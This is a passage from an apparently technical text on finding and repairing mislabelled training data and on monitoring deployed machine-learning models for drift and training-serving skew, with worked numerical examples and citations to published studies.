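| Unusual but correct | 0.30, 0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Mislabelled | 0.10, 0.05, 0.55, 0.10, 0.20 | 1.96 | −1.70 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The **average loss** over $T$ epochs is the simplest measure:

$$\bar{L}_i = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i).$$

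Separating high-loss from low-loss examples to find wrong labels works best early in training, before the network memorises them. One method that does this, DY-Bootstrap, flagged 15.5% of CIFAR-10's original training labels, though most of the flagged labels were presumably correct.

The **area under the margin** (AUM) averages the difference between the model's raw score $z$ for the recorded label and its highest score for any other label:

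$$\text{AUM}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_{\tilde{y}_i}^{(t)} - \max_{k \neq \tilde{y}_i} z_k^{(t)}\right).$$

In *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain the measure with a bird mislabelled as a dog. Training on that image makes the network more likely to predict "dog" for it, but training on similar images with correct labels makes "bird" more likely, so the margin stays negative for most of training.

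To choose the cut-off, they move $N/(c+1)$ of the $N$ examples in a dataset with $c$ classes into an invented extra class. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them, so their margins should resemble those of wrong labels. The method flags every remaining example whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of AUMs in the invented class. A second run moves a different set of examples, so that those moved in the first run can also be checked. On WebVision50, a set of images labelled by search query, removing the 17.8% of examples flagged cut the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%.

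A **forgetting event** occurs when the model gets an example right and then gets it wrong the next time. If $a_i^t$ is 1 when example $i$ is right at its $t$-th appearance and 0 when it is wrong, the count is

$$F_i = \sum_t \mathbf{1}\left[a_i^t > a_i^{t+1}\right].$$

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels. The most frequently forgotten examples had wrong labels, and the network forgot every mislabelled example at least once or never learned it. But with the original labels, only 31% of the images were never forgotten in any of five runs. Forgetting by itself is therefore weak evidence of a label error, so it makes sense to use the number of times an example is forgotten to rule out label errors.

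**Data maps** plot each example's confidence, the average probability of its recorded label, against its variability, the standard deviation of that probability:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(p_t(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) - \hat{\mu}_i\right)^2}.$$

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank reasoning questions, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the flipped ones using only a model's confidence in each label. The classifier made no mistakes on new flips. It flagged about 15,000 of the 500,000 original labels in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs and found that 76% of the flagged pairs and 4% of the unflagged ones were mislabelled or ambiguous.

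Those rates imply about 11,000 problem pairs among the flagged ones and 19,000 among the rest, so the classifier found just over a third of them. The estimate is rough because the 4% rate is based on only two pairs out of 50. It still suggests that perfect detection of artificial flips is a poor guide to how many natural errors a method will miss.

### Influence methods

Influence methods can start from a mistake the model makes on a trusted example and look for the training examples that pushed it that way. With plain gradient descent, a training step on example $z$ changes the loss on another example $z'$ by approximately

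$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(w,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w,z').$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, and the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ are (2, −1) and (1, 1). Their dot product is 1, so a gradient descent step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about 0.1. If the gradient for $z'$ were (−1, 1), the dot product would be −3, and the step would raise the loss on $z'$ by about 0.3.

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up these effects over the run. Calculating them at every step would be too expensive, so the practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints:

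$$I(z,z') = \eta_1\,g_1(z)\cdot g_1(z') + \dots + \eta_k\,g_k(z)\cdot g_k(z').$$

Here $g_i(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at that point in training.

Ranking training examples by their influence on themselves can reveal wrong labels without a trusted example. With $z' = z$, the formula becomes a weighted sum of squared gradient norms. This sum is largest for examples the model keeps fitting poorly, so it measures much the same thing as a persistently high loss.

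Garima and colleagues changed 10% of CIFAR-10's labels to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. More than 80% of these labels were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for two earlier methods. Someone who checked the 10,000 images in that fifth would find about 4,000 wrong labels.

The choice of checkpoints affects which errors rank highest. An early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

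Influence functions, one of the earlier methods, estimate how a model would change if it were retrained without a given example. They can miss duplicated errors, because removing one copy changes little while the others remain. They also assume that training has fully converged, which is rarely true of deep networks.

Results on simple images may not carry over to harder ones. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in each of two datasets and, for one wrong prediction in each, listed the ten most harmful training examples. All ten handwritten digits had flipped labels, but only three of the ten chest X-rays did. The paper treats the X-ray result as evidence that the method works, but ten X-rays picked at random would include at least three with flipped labels about a third of the time.

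### Language-model data

The table in confident learning needs a fixed list of classes, which free-form answers don't have. Yang and colleagues point out the same problem for reinforcement learning, where a wrong stored answer could be almost anything. Training histories are easier to adapt to such answers. For instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses, *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) calculates confidence and variability from the probabilities of the response tokens only. A small model may be enough for this, since *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that how quickly a small model learns each example can be used to filter data for a larger one.

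Influence methods have given mixed results on language models:

- Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them on controlled selections of the data. The examples that three methods called influential were relevant on average, but didn't always have the grammatical feature or fact in question.
- Jiao (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared methods for selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text and tracing facts. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive.
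- *For-Value* (2025) found that existing methods were generally poor at picking out clean examples from a noisy set of medical questions. It blames their assumption that training reaches a single best solution, which is hard to satisfy with noisy data.
- *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) had more success in removing noisy examples from human preference data, which developers use to train models that score responses.

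*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose the method that produces the answer they want. For a data audit, it seems sensible to use attribution scores to choose which examples to inspect, and not to delete any example based on its score alone.

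### Rare and hard examples

The main objection to all these rankings is that rare or difficult examples look much like wrong ones. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), clean examples usually have little influence on themselves because other data support them. A correctly labeled photograph of an uncommon dog breed has little of that support, so it may have high self-influence, as a mislabeled example would.

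Methods for finding faulty examples can also flag correct but unusual ones. The images that Toneva and colleagues found were most often forgotten included correctly labelled ones with unusual features, and the "harmful" chest X-rays included scans with odd patterns. Confident learning wrongly flagged a view from inside an aeroplane and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. Of the ImageNet images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 39% had correct labels.

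Deleting such examples can make a model less accurate. INCV, a method based on repeated cross-validation, removed 27.4% of CIFAR-100, whose labels are mostly correct, and the test error rose from 33.0% to 38.2%. Hard examples can also be unusually useful for training. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest third of WinoGrande, it scored 87.2% on a separate test of similar questions, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for the full set.

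Automatic removal can lower the average error: removing 13% of CIFAR-100 with AUM lowered it to 31.8%, while random removal always raised it. But a lower average error doesn't prove that the deleted labels were wrong, and removal may harm a small group that hardly affects the average.

It is better to have a person review the suspect examples before any are deleted, because deleting the correct ones would be a mistake. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) divides the training texts behind a model's mistakes into two groups. It corrects the texts that are mislabelled, and it adds more examples like the texts that are correct but resemble the other class.

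### The repairs compared

**Relabelling** keeps the example and is the best repair when someone can establish the right answer, but it can introduce new errors. In the ImageNet review, workers who spent about five seconds per image agreed on a replacement for 24.7% of the flagged labels. Experts, who took 67 seconds, agreed on one for only 17.7%, and more often decided that neither suggested label fitted. Having a model choose the new labels is cheaper, but the model's mistakes can become training targets.

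**Removal** is simple, but it can change the class balance. If a quarter of the true Bs are labelled A, removing those examples leaves 75 of every 100 Bs. Northcutt and colleagues compensate by giving each remaining B a weight of $1/0.75 \approx 1.33$.

**Down-weighting** gives suspect examples less influence on training without deleting them, and a **noise-tolerant loss** is a loss function chosen so that wrong labels do less harm. Both leave the errors in the data for the next project. Pleiss and colleagues compared several repairs on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. The wrong labels were either random or always set to the class after the correct one in the list.

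| Repair | Test error, random errors | Test error, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Remove examples with a low AUM | 12.5% | 41.3% |
| Remove examples by repeated cross-validation (INCV) | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Blend the labels with the model's predictions | 37.4% | 45.0% |
| Learn weights for the examples | 29.2% | 44.5% |
| Give the examples random weights | 22.8% | 34.8% |
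| Use a noise-tolerant loss ($L_{\text{DMI}}$) | 20.4% | 16.0% |
| Train only on the correct labels | 9.7% | 10.8% |

The best repair depends on the kind of error. AUM was the best of the methods compared for random errors but nearly useless for systematic ones, because the network learned the mistake and gave the wrong labels fairly high scores. The noise-tolerant loss did best on systematic errors, but the network failed to train at all with it on CIFAR-100.

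The random weights contain no information about which labels are wrong, yet they almost halved the error under random noise, so much of the benefit of a repair can come from making memorisation harder. The comparison also uses a weak baseline, because the researchers didn't stop the unrepaired model's training early. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments on handwritten digits, early stopping alone would have avoided most of the damage from random errors.

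**Resampling** addresses class imbalance by repeating examples of the smaller class or dropping some of the larger one. It can also change class overlap. For example, a dataset might have 90 on-time parcels and ten late ones, with similar records for five of each. These ten similar parcels form a mixed region that holds 10% of the data. If each late parcel appears nine times, the classes are equal, but the mixed region now holds 50 of the 180 rows, or 28%. A model would also learn that parcels there are late 90% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

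Resampling also duplicates wrong labels. If one of the ten "late" labels is a mistake, it now appears nine times, so labels should be corrected before resampling. The order of other repairs can matter too. Bhatia and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, did clearly better when they corrected labels before removing overlapping examples, while neural networks were less sensitive to the order.

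Some noise in the inputs may be worth keeping. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) deliberately garbled 25% to 100% of the instructions in a training set and suggests that this can make a model better at handling badly written requests. This finding doesn't justify keeping examples with wrong answers.

### Tests of whether cleaning helps

Cleaning helps when many labels are wrong. With 20% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, confident learning raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%, averaged over ten runs. With 70% wrong, accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%, probably because the model used to find the errors was poor. On Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with labels from web searches, removing the examples flagged by AUM cut the error rate from 33.5% to 29.6%.

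The benefit is much smaller on carefully labelled data. AUM flagged 2.7% of ImageNet, and removing those images barely changed the error, from 24.2% to 24.4%. Swayamdipta and colleagues also saw no large difference after removing the suspected errors from WinoGrande, which they attributed to the small number of errors.

Northcutt and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on ImageNet. They removed the flagged images in steps of 20%, retrained the network five times at each step, and compared it with networks trained after removing the same number of random images. Removing flagged images worked better than removing random ones in nearly every comparison, and on average slightly better than removing nothing.

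Their result on Amazon reviews looks stronger but is harder to interpret. The method removed about 246,000 of one million reviews, and accuracy in predicting star ratings after 50 epochs was 90.1%, compared with 84.4% without the removal. Yet they cite an estimate that less than 4% of the labels are wrong. If that is about right, at least five in six of the removed reviews had correct labels. The improvement may come largely from removing ambiguous reviews and partly from reducing overfitting, since the baseline's accuracy had fallen from 86.3% at epoch 20.

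Other evidence also suggests that repairing data helps, but it doesn't establish by how much. Shah and colleagues saw far fewer training symptoms after cleaning, and models did better when Zhu and Kang corrected the BIRD queries by hand. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether language models can do such repairs. It corrupts a set of software function calls in seven ways, hides which examples are faulty and leaves the test data clean. Some of the errors fit the required format, so format checks alone won't find them.

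### How a dirty test set hides the gain

If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, a successful repair can look like a failure. With random errors, the gain only shrinks. When 10% of two-class test labels are random flips, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$0.9a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 0.8a,$$

so a true gain of 2 points appears as 1.6.

Systematic label errors can reverse the comparison between the old model and the one trained on repaired data. Suppose annotators mislabelled the same kind of parcel in both the training and test sets, making 10% of test labels wrong. The old model is right on 90% of the correctly labelled parcels and repeats the annotators' mistake on 60% of the mislabelled ones. The model trained on repaired data is right on 92% and repeats the mistake on 20%. Measured against the faulty test labels, the old model scores 87%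 and the new one 84.8%.

| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 87.0% | 85.0% |
| After the repair | 84.8% | 90.8% |

A team that looked only at the recorded labels would throw the better model away.

Something similar seems to happen on ImageNet. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* ranked 34 models on only the mislabelled images that people could correct. NASNet, a large model, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The ranking over the whole test set hardly changed, because these images make up only about 3% of it.

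Part of that reversal probably comes from how the images were chosen. The algorithm used predictions from ResNet-50, and an image counted as correctable only if people agreed with the alternative label from those predictions. This favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably also the similar ResNet-18. A team creates the same bias if it checks only the test labels that differ from its own model's predictions.

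### Confirming a repair

The test examples should be a random sample, and the people who verify them shouldn't see the recorded labels or any model's predictions. These examples must stay out of training and out of the search for errors.

The next step is to test one change at a time. Larson and Leach corrected several defects in the tobacco documents at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from correcting the labels. If a repair removes examples, the comparison also needs a control that removes the same number from each class at random. Training should run for the same number of steps on every version of the dataset, since a smaller dataset otherwise means fewer updates.

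Each version needs several runs with different seeds. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.19 points. A gain of 0.2 points could easily be chance, but a gain of 1 point is unlikely to be.

More seeds don't make up for a small test set, but comparing the models example by example helps. Suppose that, on 2,000 verified examples, the repaired model corrects 70 of the old model's mistakes and makes 40 new ones. The gain is 1.5 points with a standard error of about 0.5, which is reasonably convincing. The 40 new mistakes are then worth reading, because if most of them belong to one rare group, the repair has probably deleted good examples from that group.

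## Monitoring data and predictions after deployment

A verified test set works because people already know the right answers, but once a model is in use, new examples arrive without them. The parcel company learns within days whether a parcel was late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a fraud may come to light only with a later chargeback, and a loan default only months after the lending decision. A bank that turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

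After deployment, data also takes a different path to the model. Training usually reads stored tables in bulk, while a live system fetches values for one case at a time, often with different code. Almeida writes on the engineering blog of the bank Nubank that different people usually build the two paths. A fault can therefore enter through the live path alone, even when the training data, training log and test score are all correct.

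### Training-serving skew

*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide for engineers at Google, defines training-serving skew as a difference between a model's performance in training and in use. The guide lists three causes: the two pipelines handle data differently, the data change after training, or the model's output influences the data it later learns from. The second cause includes ordinary drift, so for finding bugs it is more useful to define skew narrowly, as the same example reaching the model with different values in training and in use.

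*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) reports that engineers compared live logs from the Google Play app store with the training data for the same day and found a few input columns that were always present in training but always missing from the logs. In a live experiment, removing this skew raised the rate of app installs from the store's main page by 2%.

Zinkevich also reports that refreshing a table that had been out of date for six months raised Google Play's install rate by 2%. The two accounts may describe one incident, but the faults are different. If training and live use read the same stale table, their values agree, so comparing them won't reveal the problem, and only checking the table's age would.

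To test for skew, an engineer logs the values that the live model received for at least a small share of requests, then runs the same examples through the training pipeline. Each example should get exactly the same prediction both times, so a difference probably means an engineering error. One exception is when a value keeps changing, such as the number of clicks on a page, and may be different by the time the training program reads it. Training on the logged values avoids this problem. Zinkevich reports that YouTube's home page switched to this method and quality improved significantly, but gives no figure.

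A feature store supplies both training and live use from one set of column definitions. This removes the duplicated code, but if a live feed is late or empty, the store will pass on late or empty values. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes feature stores as eliminating skew by construction, which seems too strong.

### Signals and their delays

The quickest signals say the least about accuracy. The delays below are rough, since they depend on how much data passes through the system.

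| Signal | Faults it can reveal | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, missing values and ranges of incoming data | Stale table, failed join, large change of units | Minutes to hours | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Distribution of each input | Partly broken feed, small change of units, new kinds of customer | Hours to days, until a batch is large enough | Changes in the right answers |
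| Predictions and confidence | Faults in inputs the model relies on, wrong model version | Hours to days | Confident mistakes |
| Accuracy on labelled cases | Anything that harms accuracy, including concept drift | The wait for labels, plus time to collect enough of them | Cases that never get a label |

The first row mostly lists the checks run on a dataset before training, now applied to each live batch, and the main addition is freshness. The acceptable age depends on the model, and Zinkevich advises measuring how much performance falls when a model is a day, a week or a quarter old. Google Play's search model could do noticeably worse in under a month without an update.

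Predictions are worth monitoring because changes in columns that the model barely uses have little effect on them. If the share of parcels predicted late jumps from 5% to 12% overnight, something the model relies on has changed. The model's confidence is a less reliable sign of a data bug. If a failed join fills every distance with zero, all the parcels look local, and the model may predict with high confidence that they will arrive on time.

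Accuracy is the most direct signal, but it is slow to show a change even after labels start to arrive. With 500 labels a week and an accuracy of 90%, the weekly estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. It would take about four weeks of labels for a 2-point fall to reach three standard errors. In tests on supply-chain forecasts, *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that a detector based on forecast errors took 12 days to detect drift, while statistical tests took six days but raised more false alarms.

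If a model's decisions prevent labels from arriving, a team can exempt a few cases from those decisions. Zinkevich's example is a filter that blocks 75% of spam. If 1% of all messages skip the filter, it still blocks at least 74% of spam, and the exempt messages give an unbiased sample for measuring accuracy and for training.

### Two measures of drift

The population stability index (PSI) sorts a column into bins and compares each bin's old share $p_i$ with its new share $q_i$:

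$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose 50% of parcels used to travel a short distance, 30% a medium one and 20% a long one, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The three terms of the PSI are 0.022, 0 and 0.041, which add up to about 0.06. A common alarm limit is 0.2, so this shift would not trigger an alarm, although the share of long-distance parcels has grown by half.

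The same limit is far too strict for small batches. With $B$ bins, a batch of $n$ examples and a much larger reference set, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly $(B-1)/n$. For ten bins and 50 examples, that is 0.18. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with batches drawn from the reference data itself, so every alarm was false. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 examples a day, on 12 days with 150 and on fewer than two with 200. With 250 or more, there were almost no alarms.

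The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has the opposite problem. It finds the largest gap between the cumulative shares of two samples, for example between the shares of parcels that travel less than some distance. For two samples of size $n$, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

$$1.36\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With 1,000 parcels in each sample, the limit is 0.06. With a million, it is 0.002, so the test would raise an alarm if the share of parcels travelling less than 300 km moved from 40.0% to 40.2%. Such a change is probably real but too small to need action. Statistical significance alone is therefore a poor reason to raise an alarm, and it helps to also require a minimum gap based on how much the column normally varies from week to week.

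Testing many columns adds false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, and Singh concludes that it substantially reduces false alarms at some cost in sensitivity. The detailed results don't support the claimed reduction, because the number of false alarms is the same with and without the correction at every batch size. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives false alarms on at most 0.4 days in 30, whereas a 5% test on even one column should give them on about 1.5, so the uncorrected figures may come from corrected runs. The PSI results don't have this problem.

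### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Suppose the parcel model is right on 95% of short-distance parcels and 85% of long-distance ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If short-distance parcels grow to 80% of the total, every drift test will raise an alert, but accuracy will rise to 93%.

Now suppose a sorting depot closes but the inputs stay the same. Long-distance parcels used to be late 15% of the time, and the model predicts that they will all arrive on time. If 60% of them are now late, its accuracy on them falls from 85% to 40%. Its predictions and confidence stay the same because its inputs do, so accuracy is the only signal in the table that changes. For this reason, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) calls it impossible to measure a loss of performance without labels unless one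 makes further assumptions.

Leest and colleagues measured what happens when the assumption is wrong, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers really became less active. In another, a failed join set the recorded activity of a random half of the customers to zero. Both look like a drop in activity, but only the first makes customers more likely to leave. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score without using new labels. One method assumes that the population changed and gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones. Another assumes that only the recorded values changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

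| What really changed | Assume no change in F1 | Assume the population changed | Assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording (failed join) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds, but when both things changed, the two methods did worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues' method reproduces both changes on old labelled data. This generally improved the estimates, but the method needs pipeline records of what went wrong, such as which rows failed to join.

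### Drift detectors tested against performance

Drift detectors that only compare input distributions also react to shifts that don't harm performance. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point this out in *When to Trust a PFN*, a study of models that classify new tables without retraining.

Their own monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying right on a small labelled set. If the model can easily do both, the new batch is probably unlike the old data, and the monitor raises an alarm. Across 14 datasets, the monitor detected harmful shifts at least as well as the alternatives and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. However, its mathematical guarantee limits false alarms only when the inputs haven't changed at all, so it doesn't cover harmless changes.

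Monitoring the model's errors instead of its inputs doesn't fully prevent false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune error-based detectors to raise no alarms on stable data, but two of them still did. The rest raised alarms when the inputs shifted, even though the relation between inputs and answers stayed fixed. The paper counts these alarms as mistakes because they imply that the model needs retraining. That may be too harsh, since a simple model can fit the new range of inputs badly, in which case retraining on examples from that range would help.

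*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* studied chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that performance alone was a poor proxy for drift. The detectors' effectiveness also depended heavily on sample size. These findings are a reason to monitor both performance and drift, and to decide beforehand which should trigger a response. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tests only whether performance has fallen too far.

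In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) directly tested whether better detection gives better models. For each of four artificial tasks, they generated 500 streams of 1,000 examples, with one sudden change near the middle of each stream. The models kept learning throughout and restarted from scratch whenever a detector raised an alarm. In the task with the most severe change, where the labels flip, detecting the change clearly lowered the error. In a task with a mild change, models whose detector found the change did worse than models with no detector.

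False alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of task, model and detector. Even correct alarms could do harm when there were several. More correct alarms were associated with higher error in 12 of the 29 combinations tested, and with lower error in only two. Much of this probably comes from the response to the alarms. A model that forgets everything halfway through a stream of 1,000 examples has little time to recover, whereas a company that retrains on a year of records would lose much less. The experiment is therefore better evidence against drastic automatic responses than against detection.

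### What practitioners do

For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who had deployed models. Several send logs to a database and view them on dashboards. Three described charts of predictions over time with automatic alerts. One gets an alert when the system automatically approves fewer insurance claims than usual, and another when a live feed has missing data. They also compare current predictions with those of previous weeks by eye, because they don't trust alerts to catch a gradual decline.

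Two of the problems they described have no easy technical solution. One participant's team is not allowed to store client data because it is so sensitive, so the team cannot compare logged inputs with training data. It relies on weaker signals, such as user complaints and comments. Another participant recalled that someone changed a database query without telling the operations team. Nothing crashed, but the company used the wrong data in business decisions, and the mistake could have cost close to millions of euros. The company added automatic alerts afterwards.

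A sample of thirteen people, all in Europe and recruited through the researchers' own networks and social media, can't show how common any practice is. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering 37 academic and 57 other sources. The techniques those sources cover most are fixed thresholds, logging, automatic alerts and dashboards. Software usually detects problems and sends alerts, while people choose what to monitor and work out what went wrong. Finding the cause of a problem is the most frequently reported difficulty, appearing in 31 sources.

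These counts describe what people write about, and 39 of the sources are websites for monitoring tools. There is little evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report tests in live use. Only two sources describe monitoring concept drift by name. That probably understates the coverage, because anyone who tracks accuracy would notice harmful concept drift without calling it that. Ten sources raise privacy as an obstacle to monitoring, and six offer some help, mostly through access controls and audit records. Those measures don't help a team that isn't allowed to store the data.

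Teams also seem slow to adopt checks before something goes wrong. Baylor and colleagues recall that when Google first built automatic validation of new models into its platform, no product team had asked for it and few switched it on. Teams that later had a fault it would have prevented were eager to use it. Baylor and colleagues also found that people switch off data checks that raise too many false alarms or are hard to understand. An engineer can tell where to look from "Distance is missing for 40% of parcels", but not from a PSI of 0.23.

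### The decision after an alarm

A broken feed and a real change in the world can trigger the same alarm, so the first step is to check whether the data are correct. Rerunning a few hundred logged cases through the training pipeline will reveal skew between training and serving, and checking the same cases against their original source will reveal faults that both pipelines share. If the data are correct, the next step is to measure accuracy on recent labels, or to pay people to label a sample if none have arrived.

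| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The live values are wrong, missing or stale | Repair the feed, and use a fallback until it works |
| The trouble began with a new model or new code | Roll back to the previous version |
| The data are right, but accuracy has fallen | Retrain on recent data and test on later data |
| The data are right and accuracy has held | Leave the model alone and update the monitor's reference data |

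A fallback can be a fixed rule or a simpler model that doesn't use the broken column. Rolling back the model won't help if the feed is broken, because the old version will receive the same bad values. Rolling back is still a sensible first step when an alarm coincides with a release, because it is quick and easy to undo.

Retraining may not restore the old accuracy. In *DriftGuard*, forecast errors rose from 4.8% of total volume to 12.6% under mild drift, and the system's automatic repair reduced them to 6.9%. Under severe drift, they rose to 21.7% and fell to 9.8% after repair, about twice the original level. Retraining can even make a model worse if the new data are only noisier. Vaquet and Hinder cite earlier work on cases where the labels become less reliable but the best possible decision rule stays the same, so what the model had already learned is still valid.

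Retraining on a faulty feed is a serious mistake because it hides the fault. Suppose the model has learned that parcels travelling more than 500 km tend to be late, and the parcel feed then switches from kilometres to miles. A 500 km trip now appears as 311, so the model misses many late parcels and triggers an alarm. If the team retrains on the new data, the model learns a threshold of 311, accuracy recovers and the alarm stops. Validation does not reveal the fault because the validation data come from the same feed. When somebody repairs the feed, the new model will wrongly predict that a 400 km parcel will be late, and the repair will appear to have caused the error.

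A training period that includes the switch causes a different problem, because a recorded distance of 400 can mean either 400 km or 644 km. It is therefore safer to turn off automatic retraining as soon as a data alarm sounds. After the repair, the team can recompute the affected days from the raw records, or leave them out if those records are gone. The team should also test the new model on trusted data from before the fault, where a model that had learned distances in miles would fail at once.
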